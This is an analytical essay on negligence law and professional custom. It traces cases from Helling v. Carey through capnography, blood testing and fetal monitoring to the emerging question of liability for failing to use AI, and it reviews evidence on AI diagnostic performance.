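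In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington reversed the verdict. Judge Hunter quoted Holmes on the difference between what people usually do and what they ought to do, and Hand's passage from *The T.J. Hooper* on trades that lag behind. He italicized Hand's statement that even universal disregard of some precautions does not excuse omitting them. Hand could have decided his case without that principle because some tugs had radios, but Hunter relied on it because nobody disputed that the whole specialty left younger patients untested.

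Hunter also held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law and sent the case back for a jury to decide only the damages. He wrote that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that there was "no judgment factor involved". In the aircraft case, by contrast, Justice Stewart had held that a jury should not consider the missing radar.

Judge Utter, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but doubted that the doctors' conduct should be called negligence. He thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call doctors careless when they had taken every usual precaution. In his view, the court was choosing which of two blameless parties should bear the loss, which came close to strict liability (liability without fault). He would have imposed strict liability only where a well-known, harmless test gave definitive results, early treatment could stop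 the disease, and the damage from missing it was permanent.

### Did the court count the false alarms?

Neither opinion adequately addressed people who would have a high reading but no disease. Utter called the results definitive, but later in his opinion he said that a high reading requires other tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma. Eye pressure is an imperfect guide, since some people develop glaucoma at normal pressure and many people with high pressure never lose any sight.

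To find one patient with glaucoma, ophthalmologists would have had to test roughly 25,000 people under 40. If one healthy person in 50 had a high reading, they would also have sent about 500 healthy people for further tests. Since the disease can begin at any age, they would have had to repeat the testing every few years.

The test could still have been worth doing. Suppose a jury valued the loss of a young woman's sight at $1 million, a very large sum in 1968. A risk of one in 25,000 then comes to $40 a patient. If the test cost a few dollars and a follow-up examination cost $100, false alarms would add about $2 per patient tested, and even several rounds of testing might cost less than $40. The result would be different if the test missed half the cases or if doctors treated many people who did not need it. The judges had testimony about the odds and a general statement that the test was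 cheap, but no figure for false alarms. It would have been better to argue about that figure before a jury.

The experts may also have been wrong about custom. A survey of ophthalmologists that the law professor Jerry Wiley conducted after the case suggested that many had already been testing patients under 40. If so, Helling could have won under the ordinary custom rule with better witnesses.

### What became of *Helling*

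The Washington legislature responded to *Helling* in 1975 with a statute that measured doctors by the skill, care and learning possessed by others in their profession. Many doctors expected the statute to overturn *Helling*, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the state's Supreme Court held that the principle had survived. An earlier draft had referred to the care that others practised, and the court reasoned that the change mattered because doctors may possess more skill than they use.

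*Gates* also showed how much judgment the simple pressure test could involve. The patient, a 54-year-old woman, had a borderline reading, and she complained that her ophthalmologist had not gone on to other easy checks, such as dilating her pupils to see the optic nerve better.

Few judges elsewhere followed *Helling*. A California appeals court rejected it in *Barton v. Owen* (1977), and the Healthcare Perspectives Blog found no reported New Jersey decision that cited it. New Jersey's Supreme Court said in a footnote in *Klimko v. Rose* that a professional custom is not conclusive when a risk is obvious and a precaution is available, but it has done little with the idea since.

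The custom rule weakened anyway, though less dramatically. Peters described a retreat from it in *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law*, and later estimated that about 40 per cent of states used the language of reasonable care. In those states experts still explain what a competent doctor would do, but a doctor who followed custom can lose if a reasonable doctor would have done more. Unlike Hunter, judges who use this test do not normally decide the medical question themselves.

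In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often follow them. Section 5 defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" who work in comparable conditions. What the profession regards as competent usually matches common practice, but not always. The standard also depends on the state of medical knowledge and the resources available where the doctor works, so a rural clinic would not have to own everything a university hospital owns.

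The restatement's drafters did not want to revive *Helling*. Their comment on section 5 says the case "has been roundly criticized and is regarded as anomalous". Under the restatement, a patient can argue that competent doctors have moved ahead of common practice, but she would struggle to argue that the whole profession is wrong. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article in the American Medical Association's journal, calls the change a move towards patient-centred care but says many courts will probably keep relying on prevailing practice.

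Under section 6 of the restatement, a jury may accept that a doctor took reasonable care because they followed an authoritative practice guideline, but a patient cannot prove a breach just by showing that the doctor ignored one. If a guideline recommended a new monitor and a hospital did not buy it, the patient would still need an expert to say that competent hospitals had it. English law is more favourable to the patient because it expects a doctor to explain a departure from guidance.

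The restatement's approach has a sensible basis, since doctors fear that courts will turn guidelines into rules for every patient. But under this approach, a professional body can recommend a safer device without making its members much more likely to lose a lawsuit for not having it.

### The missing carbon dioxide monitor

On 7 November 1987, LaVerne Thompson, a healthy 36-year-old, had an abortion and a tubal ligation under general anaesthetic at the Washington Hospital Center, in the District of Columbia. A nurse-anaesthetist inserted an oxygen tube that should have gone into her windpipe. Her family alleged that it went into her oesophagus, which leads to the stomach. The supervising anaesthetist watched her chest rise and listened for breath sounds on both sides. About five minutes later, the surgeon noticed that her blood was unusually dark. The nurse checked her vital signs and found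 them stable. Her heart stopped soon afterwards. The team revived her, but she never regained awareness of her surroundings.

The operating room did not have a capnograph, a device that measures the carbon dioxide in the air a patient breathes out. Air from the stomach contains very little carbon dioxide, so the reading quickly shows when a breathing tube is in the wrong place. The nurse and the anaesthetist settled during the trial, leaving the hospital as the only defendant. The jury awarded Thompson $4.586 million and her husband $63,000.

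The hospital appealed, arguing that no standard had required a capnograph at the time. In *Washington v. Washington Hosp. Center* (1990), the D.C. Court of Appeals decided that a jury could reasonably find that a careful specialist hospital, judged by national standards, would have supplied one in November 1987. The court did not rule that every such hospital needed one, and another jury might have found for the hospital on the same evidence.

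That evidence was mixed. The family's expert, Dr Steen, said his own hospital in Los Angeles had the monitors by 1985 and named four other specialist hospitals that had installed them. He could not say how many hospitals nationwide had them. He relied on two documents. In one, from October 1986, the American Society of Anesthesiologists said that anaesthetists were "encouraged" to use carbon dioxide monitoring. In the other, the Harvard hospitals called it "an emerging standard" that was "strongly preferred". Neither document described monitoring as an established requirement.

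The defence's own witnesses supplied the missing evidence, according to a published brief of *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center*. The hospital's expert, Dr Tinker of the University of Iowa, said that his own hospital had put monitors in every operating room by early 1986 and that many others were converting by 1987. Dr Murray, who chaired the defendant hospital's anaesthesia department, had asked it in writing to buy monitors for its operating rooms, saying that without them it would "fail to meet the national standard of care". He testified that no such standard had existed in November 1987, but the jury was entitled to believe his request, which he had written before anyone was hurt.

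*From the Literature* (Cass, 1991), a review in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter, dates the request for the monitors to December 1986 or January 1987. Dr Murray had wanted them working by July, four months before the operation. The hospital still had no monitor despite a written warning from its own senior specialist, whereas Northwest Airlines could explain why it had rejected radar.

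The medical case for the device was already strong. Cass describes a 1986 review of 16 common ways to detect a tube in the oesophagus, which found all but one flawed or misleading and recommended carbon dioxide measurement whenever possible. The anaesthetist had relied on two of the older methods, the patient's chest movements and her breath sounds.

Hospitals could also act quickly. New Jersey later required the monitors and gave its hospitals six months to comply. In Massachusetts, an insurer offered anaesthetists lower premiums from July 1987 if they used capnographs and oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Within six months, 97 per cent of the anaesthetists it insured had installed both. Cass concluded that equipment usually arrived about six months after a standard was adopted. The insurer's figures date from around the time of Thompson's injury or later, so they are better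 evidence of how fast hospitals could adopt the monitors than of how many already had.

The foundation's newsletter also printed a sharp objection, *Apnea Issue More Important Than Monitors* (Hamilton, 1992). Hamilton, an anaesthetist who had supported the development of capnographs, did not dispute the award. He complained that Cass's review discussed the monitor at length but did not mention the anaesthetists' decision to stop a healthy woman's breathing for a very minor operation. He thought a tubal ligation did not require this. A patient who can breathe for herself is unlikely to die because a tube is in the wrong place.

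Hamilton thought that official standards made it easy for doctors to blame a missing machine for a bad decision. He also noted that the foundation's sponsors included makers of monitoring equipment, and that a $4.5 million judgment would frighten many hospitals into buying the equipment, although he did not accuse the foundation of marketing.

His point also matters in law. A patient's lawyer has reason to concentrate on the missing device, because it is easy to explain and the hospital can afford to pay. There may have been a cheaper precaution that nobody in court had a reason to raise. But whatever the anaesthetist should have done for Thompson, many operations require anaesthetists to stop a patient's breathing, and a hospital that performs them needs a reliable way to notice a misplaced tube.

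The lawyers also barely addressed the important question of whether the capnograph would have prevented the injury. Cass points out that everyone assumed it would have. But someone still had to look at it and react in time, and the surgeon's warning about dark blood had already given them a chance to react.

### Testing donated blood for AIDS risk

There was no licensed blood test for HIV until March 1985. Blood banks already knew in 1983 that transfusions might transmit AIDS, and some scientists proposed testing donations for antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus as a substitute. Many of the people then at highest risk of AIDS had also had hepatitis B, so the test would catch many of the dangerous donations. It would also lead blood banks to discard a lot of safe blood from people who had recovered from hepatitis, and almost all blood banks decided against using it.

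Two patients who received infected blood in the first half of 1983 sued, and American appeal courts decided both cases in 1992. In *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank*, the patient was a baby who had heart surgery in San Francisco. A jury found the blood bank negligent, but the trial judge set that finding aside and the California Court of Appeal agreed. No blood bank in the country was using the hepatitis test for this purpose at the time. The court treated blood banking as a professional activity and judged it by accepted practice, so an expert's opinion that the banks should have done more was not enough.

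In *United Blood Services v. Quintana*, the Supreme Court of Colorado also treated blood banks as professionals but reached a different result. The jury had found for the blood bank after the trial judge prevented the patient from fully challenging the industry's standards, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that following the profession's practice creates a presumption of reasonable care, which a patient can rebut with expert evidence that the practice itself was unreasonably deficient and that much safer procedures were readily available.

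The same argument about a test that hardly anyone used therefore failed as a matter of law in California but went to a jury in Colorado. Neither court followed *Helling* by ruling that the defendant should have used the test. The Colorado court left that question to the jury and placed the burden of proof on the patient. That seems the best of the three approaches for a test with real drawbacks, because the jury could hear the blood bank's case about shortages and discarded donations and the patient's case about deaths that the test might have prevented.

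The Colorado rule carries a risk of hindsight bias. By 1992, everyone in the courtroom knew how many people had died from infected transfusions. The blood banks had made their decision when the cause of AIDS was still uncertain and few transfusion cases were known. A jury would have to set aside most of what it knew about the danger to judge that decision fairly.

### Monitoring babies during labour

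Most of these patients argued that doctors had adopted a device too slowly. But obstetricians adopted electronic fetal monitoring before they had good evidence that it worked, and the custom rule then helped make it compulsory.

The monitor continuously records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. Changes in the pattern can be a sign that the baby is short of oxygen, and a doctor may then deliver it quickly by caesarean. The older method is for a midwife or nurse to listen to the heartbeat at regular intervals.

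Few obstetricians knew of the electronic fetal monitor in 1970. By 1985 they used it in most labours, and *Electronic Fetal Monitoring and Obstetrical Malpractice* (1985) described it as the prevailing medical and legal standard of care. Experts were telling courts the same thing. In *Jones v. Karraker* (1982), an Illinois appeal court upheld a jury's finding that failing to use fetal monitoring was a breach. In *First National Bank of Chicago v. Porter* (1983) and *Walker v. United States* (1985), judges accepted that going without the monitor fell below the standard, but the families lost because they could not prove that monitoring would have prevented the injury.

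Meanwhile, the first trials of electronic fetal monitoring had discouraging results. In 1976 Haverkamp and colleagues reported on 483 women with high-risk pregnancies, randomly assigned to the monitor or to a nurse who listened to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. The babies in the two groups did equally well, but the caesarean rate was 16.5 per cent with the monitor and 6.8 per cent without it.

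The largest trial, in Dublin, covered almost 13,000 labours and was published in 1985. Twelve babies in the monitored group had seizures soon after birth, compared with 27 in the other group. Doctors hoped this benefit meant less brain damage, but at age four, 12 children in the monitored group and 10 in the other had cerebral palsy. Preventing cerebral palsy had been one of the main reasons for buying the machines, and it was the injury behind many of the largest lawsuits.

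Later trials did not change these findings much. Alfirevic and colleagues (2017) combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women in a review for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence. Continuous monitoring halved the number of newborns with seizures, which were rare in either group. It raised the number of caesareans by about 63 per cent, and the reviewers found no clear difference in deaths or cerebral palsy. Only two trials measured cerebral palsy, so monitoring could still modestly raise or lower the risk.

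The caesareans came largely from false alarms. Many healthy babies have heart patterns that look worrying for a while, and an obstetrician who sees a worrying trace has strong reasons to operate, including the fear that a lawyer will show it to a jury. Anyone applying Hand's method to the monitor in 1985 would have had to count those operations as part of its burden. A court applying the custom rule had no reason to count them, because it considered only what competent obstetricians did.

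An obstetrician who chose in 1985 to listen to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, instead of using an electronic monitor, could have cited the Dublin trial, published that year. But they would have faced experts who could truthfully say that most of the profession used the monitor. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists later accepted listening at intervals as a proper alternative for women with uncomplicated labours.

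## What have judges and professional bodies said about failing to use AI?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held anyone negligent for failing to use an AI system, and few claims about AI of any kind have reached judgment. The lawyers who surveyed English law for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026 saw no reason why negligence could not cover harm caused by AI failures. But the Law Gazette quotes them as saying that negligence "does not appear to have been so applied to date".

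American judges have dealt with more disputes over AI, but the best-known cases concern people who used it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

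It is too early to conclude much from the lack of rulings, because lawsuits over injuries take years and courts judge defendants by what they could have used at the time. A judgment in 2026 would usually concern a scan that a radiologist read several years earlier, when the software was worse and fewer hospitals had it. Many claims also settle without a ruling. For now, the best guides are an official statement of English law, a few remarks by judges in disputes that were not about negligence, and the positions of professional bodies.

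### The UK taskforce's test

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. According to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it. Six barristers wrote the 130-page statement after a public consultation. Matthew Lavy, who led them, told the Law Gazette that they had deliberately avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be, so the passage on non-use is their reading of current law.

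Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports that a court would ask whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism should have used AI" in the circumstances. The answer would depend on any regulations and guidance of professional bodies, and on expert evidence about what competent professionals in the field do. The drafters regarded AI as a tool, and thought deciding whether to use it was no different from deciding whether to use any other.

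The test is what a professional *should* have done, but it relies on expert evidence about what professionals *do*. This matters a lot when a system is good but few people have adopted it. If the experts can say only that competent radiologists read scans unaided, the patient will probably lose.

The patient could still argue that reading scans unaided has no logical basis, which is the *Bolitho* exception. Clyde & Co, who read the statement this way, think a court might criticise a radiologist whose decision not to use an effective system did not withstand logical analysis, but they expect the *Bolam* test to remain central. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters, puts the rule more narrowly in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, writing that a professional could be liable where a competent colleague *would* have used AI. On that wording, a patient has little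 chance until the profession has started to adopt AI.

The statement does not bind any court. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the taskforce itself disclaims any relevance to particular circumstances, but the firm expects judges to take notice of the statement. The High Court has already adopted the taskforce's earlier view that cryptoassets are property, in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), where an insurer had paid a ransom in bitcoin.

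Judges will probably get less help from the new statement on non-use. Whether a radiologist should have used a particular system in a particular year depends on trial results, prices and what other hospitals were doing, and each court will have to hear evidence on those. Whether bitcoin is property, by contrast, is a question of law that a group of good lawyers can answer for everyone.

### The radiologist, the auditor and the solicitor

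Browne Jacobson set out the drafters' three examples of professionals who might be negligent for not using AI. In one, a radiologist fails to use a system that is "extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours" and that could have been obtained at a reasonable cost.

These two conditions are similar to what Learned Hand weighed in the tugboat case, whether a device works and whether it is inexpensive. Assuming them also settles most of what the parties would dispute in a real case. The example therefore gives little help to a patient whose hospital turned down a moderately good system, or an excellent but expensive one.

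The example also uses the word "effective" without mentioning false alarms or how many of the tumours the radiologist would have found anyway. Software that marked every shadow on every scan would find all the tumours but be useless. In the example, the radiologist is the person at fault, although in the NHS the employer normally buys the software.

In the auditor example, an auditor fails to use AI to look for anomalies and fraud in a business with too many similar transactions for any human team to practically review each one. Auditors have traditionally tested a sample instead. Software can examine every transaction, which extra staff could not do, much as the radio gave the tug captains forecasts they could not get otherwise. The auditor's judgment is still needed, because someone has to investigate whatever the software flags. This may be the strongest of the three examples, at least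 where the software does not raise more flags than people can follow up.

The solicitor example is the mildest. In it, a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts, which hear England's larger commercial disputes, fails to advise a client that it may wish to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. The solicitor does not have to use the tool, and the client may turn it down. The example also has support in those courts' procedural rules, which already expect the parties to consider such software and to explain a decision against it when there are a great many documents.

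When the taskforce published its draft, litigator Caroline Hearn said that failing to use AI in document review might one day lead to claims against professionals, according to Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert*.

### Careful use as a condition

The drafters listed more ways to be negligent by using AI than by avoiding it. Legal Futures reports that professionals should investigate a system before relying on it, especially if it is new or from an untested provider. They should make sure that someone has tested it for the task, and be able to explain broadly how it works. A solicitor who puts a client's confidential papers into an insecure system is very likely to be in breach, as is a professional who does not oversee the system's output.

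These requirements also affect claims about non-use. Clyde & Co explain that a professional cannot use a system with reasonable care if she does not understand it. She can therefore hardly be at fault for not using it on the day it goes on sale. She needs time to test it, train on it and check how it handles her own patients or clients. New York's judges gave railways similar time to test and experiment with their engines.

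But this defence should weaken with time. A hospital that tested a system on its own scans and found it disappointing could explain its decision, much as Northwest Airlines could explain why it had rejected radar, but a hospital that had never looked at a system could not say that it was still being careful. Clyde & Co advise defendants to preserve evidence of a tool's training, validation and known limits. A hospital that decides against a system would be wise to keep similar records.

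Insurers can react before any judge does. Browne Jacobson and Clyde & Co both urge them to review their policies, and Clyde & Co warn that the wording may leave it unclear whether a policy covers losses from AI-assisted decisions. Insurers would probably treat a claim for *not* using AI as an ordinary negligence claim that falls under existing cover. That would give them a reason to ask doctors and solicitors what software they use, and perhaps to charge less to those who use AI, as a Massachusetts insurer did for anaesthetists with carbon dioxide monitors.

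Some commentary goes further than the statement. Browne Jacobson suggest that professionals may soon be unable to regard AI as optional. Three invented examples, each with favourable facts, are weak support for that, and law firms that advise on AI have some commercial interest in their clients worrying about it.

### The judge who preferred the software

A dispute over how to search emails is probably the closest a court has come to deciding whether someone must use a better machine. Pauline Hyles, a Black woman who worked for New York City's Finance Department, sued for discrimination, alleging that in 2008 the department demoted her, cut her pay and gave her job to a white man. In American lawsuits each side must search its own records and hand over what is relevant, and the two sides could not agree on how the City should search.

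The City wanted to search for documents using keywords. Hyles's lawyers wanted it to use technology-assisted review, also known as predictive coding, in which lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant and software learns from those choices to find the other relevant ones. The City refused because of the cost and because it doubted that the two sides, who had disagreed about everything else, could agree on which documents to train the software with.

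In *Hyles v. City of New York* (Peck, 2016), the magistrate judge gave "a decisive 'NO'" when asked whether he could force the City to use document-review software, although he would have liked the City to use it. He had approved the software's use in 2012, in a decision he called "seminal," and described himself as a judicial advocate for it. He wrote that Hyles was "absolutely" right that it was generally cheaper, more efficient and better than keyword searching.

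In two earlier cases in which courts had refused to impose the software, the party doing the searching had already spent more than a million dollars. New York City had spent little or nothing, so it could not argue that it was too late to change methods, and Peck had to decide the question directly. He relied on a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose guidance many American judges follow, that the party holding the documents is best placed to choose how to search them. The law required a search with reasonable and proportionate results, not perfection or the "best" tool. The City might have to search again if Hyles later showed that it had missed too much.

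Peck added that technology-assisted review might one day be "so widely used that it might be unreasonable" to refuse it, but that "we are not there yet".

Peck's test was how many people used the software. Research studies had already convinced him that it was better, but he did not think that was enough. Hand, by contrast, held the tug owner liable although he thought that only one line supplied its tugs with radios. A judge who applied Peck's remark to a hospital would wait for other hospitals to buy the scan-reading system before finding it negligent not to use one, however good the trial results were.

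There are good reasons not to apply the remark directly to medical negligence. Hyles wanted an order before the search had taken place, when nobody knew whether the City's method would fail, whereas a patient sues after the tumour has been missed. Peck compared the choice of software to the choice between a paralegal and a senior lawyer, which courts also leave to the parties. Negligence law does not tell hospitals in advance how to staff a department either, but courts can decide afterwards whether the care was good enough. The patient is closer to the position Hyles would have been in if she had come back with proof of what the keyword search had missed.

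The stakes also differ, because a poor search can lose someone a lawsuit but the court can order a new search, while the harm from a late cancer diagnosis usually cannot be undone. Even a judge who agreed with everything Peck wrote could therefore reasonably expect more of a hospital than of a city's legal department.

Later rulings have changed little. A federal magistrate judge in California refused a similar request in litigation over Viagra in October 2016. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), a Kansas magistrate judge ordered a plaintiff to pay for a technology-assisted review that he had pressed for and that had turned up few relevant documents. As that case suggests, software that beats keyword searching on average may still be poor value on a particular set of documents, and a court will want to know about the set in dispute.

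### Lawyers' competence and lawyers' bills

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model ethics rules for lawyers, which most states have adopted in some form. Since 2012, the commentary on the competence rule has advised lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. Most of the opinion is about dangers such as invented citations, leaks of client information, and supervisors who fail to check their staff's work. But the committee also thought it conceivable that lawyers would eventually have to use these tools to do certain tasks competently. In the meantime, it wanted lawyers to learn enough about the tools relevant to their work to make an informed choice about whether to use them.

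This is a duty to know about AI, which is much weaker than a duty to use it. A lawyer who tried a research tool and decided that it made too many mistakes would satisfy the opinion, but one who had never considered whether to use AI might not. A breach of the ethics rules does not by itself entitle a client to damages, although a court may treat it as evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care. Two years later, the taskforce was more definite and described liability as already possible rather than eventually possible.

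Lawyers may first notice the pressure to use AI in their fees. The ABA committee said that a lawyer who uses AI to finish a task much faster may be acting unreasonably by charging the same flat fee as before. An Ontario judge had already commented on hours that a lawyer might have saved by using AI.

In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), Justice Whitten decided how much of the winning side's legal costs the losing side should pay. He saw no need for the outside legal research on the bill, and he reduced the total. He added that using artificial intelligence would no doubt have cut the lawyers' preparation time significantly.

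The remark is weaker evidence that courts will soon expect lawyers to use AI than commentators often suggest. Whitten made it in passing and was not deciding whether anyone had been negligent. In Ontario, as in England, the loser pays only the winner's reasonable costs, so the worst outcome for the winner's lawyers on this point is that the loser does not cover all of their hours. Whitten also did not need to compare the quality of the two methods, which would be the main issue if a client lost a case because a lawyer had overlooked a precedent.

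Still, the ruling suggests how an expectation that lawyers use AI might form without a negligence case. Reducing a legal bill is a small decision that needs no expert evidence, and hardly anyone appeals it. If enough judges reduced bills this way, firms would adopt the tools to get paid, and an expert witness could then truthfully say that competent lawyers used them. Both Peck and the UK taskforce would look for that evidence.

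### What American doctors have asked for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, published a framework on liability for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. It gives separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) presents the framework as building on the AMA's recent guidance for organisations that adopt AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's main argument, that doctors should not have to keep AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework also criticises indemnification clauses, which can leave the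 buyer of a system paying for claims against its maker.

In the second week of November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended, according to Bettelheim. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA also wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for that product's harmful errors.

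All of this concerns harm from *using* AI. The protection Bettelheim describes covers doctors who used a product as intended, not doctors sued for not using one. The AMA was aware of that risk, because its advice to state medical societies described the problem as doctors' liability for the "use or non-use" of AI tools (AMA, 2024). The AMA's focus on harm from use is understandable, since doctors have already seen software make mistakes, while no court has yet blamed a doctor for not having it. In most states the custom rule would also protect a doctor who worked without AI, as long as most colleagues did the same.

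But that protection could end sooner if the AMA's proposals became law. Suppose two doctors miss the same tumour, one after using an AI system as intended and the other without it. The proposed law would shield the first doctor from liability, while the second would have only the ordinary defence that her colleagues work the same way. Cautious doctors would start using the software for the legal shield alone. As more did so, fewer experts could say that competent doctors went without it, and the second doctor's defence would disappear.

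The rule on compulsory tools, however, discourages hospitals from requiring AI. A hospital that required its radiologists to use a system would take on responsibility for the system's errors that it would not otherwise have. Shipowners once had a similar reason to delay buying radar.

The easiest way for a hospital to avoid liability for non-use would be to buy the software and make it optional. The hospital could then say that it had provided a good system and let radiologists decide whether to use it. If a radiologist did not open it and missed a tumour that it would have marked, the decision not to use it would have been hers. Jurors may not be forgiving, since mock jurors in experiments have been harsher on radiologists who missed what an AI system had found. The AMA's policy could therefore move claims about non-use from hospitals to the doctors the AMA represents.

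## How strong is the evidence that AI outperforms clinicians?

The UK taskforce's example assumed that the AI system worked, but a patient in a real case would have to prove it. The evidence is good for breast screening, where a large randomised trial supports using AI alongside radiologists. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have outperformed doctors by wide margins on written cases, but researchers have only begun to test them in live patient care.

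A court would want to know whether patients like the claimant do better when clinicians like the defendant use the system. Exam questions provide little evidence of this. Written cases provide more relevant evidence, studies of stored records and images are more relevant still, and trials that randomly assign real patients to care with or without the AI are the most relevant of these. Once a hospital has installed a system, it can also monitor whether the system works there, which a trial elsewhere cannot show.

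### Exam questions and published puzzles

In October 2026, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* tested a range of AI models on 1,273 questions. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 96.86 per cent correctly. This is good evidence that the model knows a lot of medicine. But an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, while a doctor has to work out which facts to look for and when to stop looking.

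A team at Microsoft built a harder test from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published to teach doctors (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). The doctor or AI started with two or three sentences about a patient, then had to ask questions, order tests and commit to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answered the questions and supplied the test results, making up plausible ones for tests that the patient's real doctors had never ordered.

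Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the most likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, the system diagnosed 79.9 per cent of the cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400. A more expensive version reached 85.5 per cent. The 21 doctors who tried the 56 most recent cases averaged 19.9 per cent at a cost of $2,963, and the best doctor got 41 per cent.

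The doctors were at a disadvantage. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, although many of the cases needed a specialist. The researchers also told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the answers were on the internet. A family doctor with a difficult case would normally look things up, ask a colleague and refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this and asked whether it would be fairer to compare the AI with a hospital's whole team.

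A newer version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO scored about 83 per cent, against about 36 per cent for doctors who could look things up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). One simulated patient kept falling, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had a history of stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

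Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system was still more than twice as accurate as the generalists. But the comparison was a simulation, as *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) also pointed out. Microsoft plans to let real patients use the system at an American medical centre.

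The 2025 results are weaker evidence of negligence than the gap between the AI and the doctors suggests, although Berz cites them as an example of AI exceeding human ability and a patient's lawyer would probably do the same. If four doctors in five miss a diagnosis, missing it does not fall below the professional standard. The patient would have to argue that the doctor should have realised the case was too difficult for them and consulted the software. The test also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses disease in healthy people. A court would need that figure to assess the burden of using the system.

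### Emergency patients' records

Real hospital records are a better test because nobody has edited them for teaching. In April 2026, a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a study in *Science* comparing OpenAI's o1-preview model with two senior internal medicine doctors. Two other senior doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the AI, Fortune (2026) reported. The model worked only from emergency patients' electronic records, with the limited information doctors had at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

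*Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that a large language model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67 per cent of early emergency cases, compared with about 50 to 55 per cent for doctors. In a separate exercise that scored explanations of reasoning and next steps, the model earned a perfect score in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for senior doctors.

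The gap in the emergency cases is much smaller than in Microsoft's puzzles, and probably closer to what a hospital could expect. It is also more credible, because both sides had the same information. But the comparison used only two doctors, who were internists rather than emergency specialists, and they read about the patients without being able to see, question or examine them. On the other hand, the model was already old. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had appeared more than a year before, and newer models are considerably stronger.

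The researchers called for trials in live care and did not conclude that hospitals should let AI diagnose patients by itself. Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

Researchers have started testing AI with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a conversational system in a primary care clinic. Feasibility studies examine whether clinicians can use a tool safely and practically, and they are usually too small to show that it outperforms a doctor.

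In one early trial, doctors who used certified diagnostic software saved time, but their diagnoses were no more accurate, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Yesil sells AI services, so it had no obvious reason to publicise a disappointing result. One trial cannot settle the matter for other products, but it shows why a high score on written cases is not enough. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are not yet safe for autonomous clinical decision support.

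### Stored scans

Software that reads medical images has been tested for longer, often on old scans. A hospital archive contains thousands of scans from patients whose outcomes are now known, so researchers can run the software on them and compare its answers with the radiologists' decisions. The two main measures are sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader flags, and specificity, the share of people without cancer whom the reader clears.

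*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms (breast X-rays) from five NHS screening services. The system flagged 54.1 per cent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first radiologist to read each scan. Both figures look low because the researchers also counted cancers that emerged during 39 months of follow-up, some of which nobody could have seen on the original scan.

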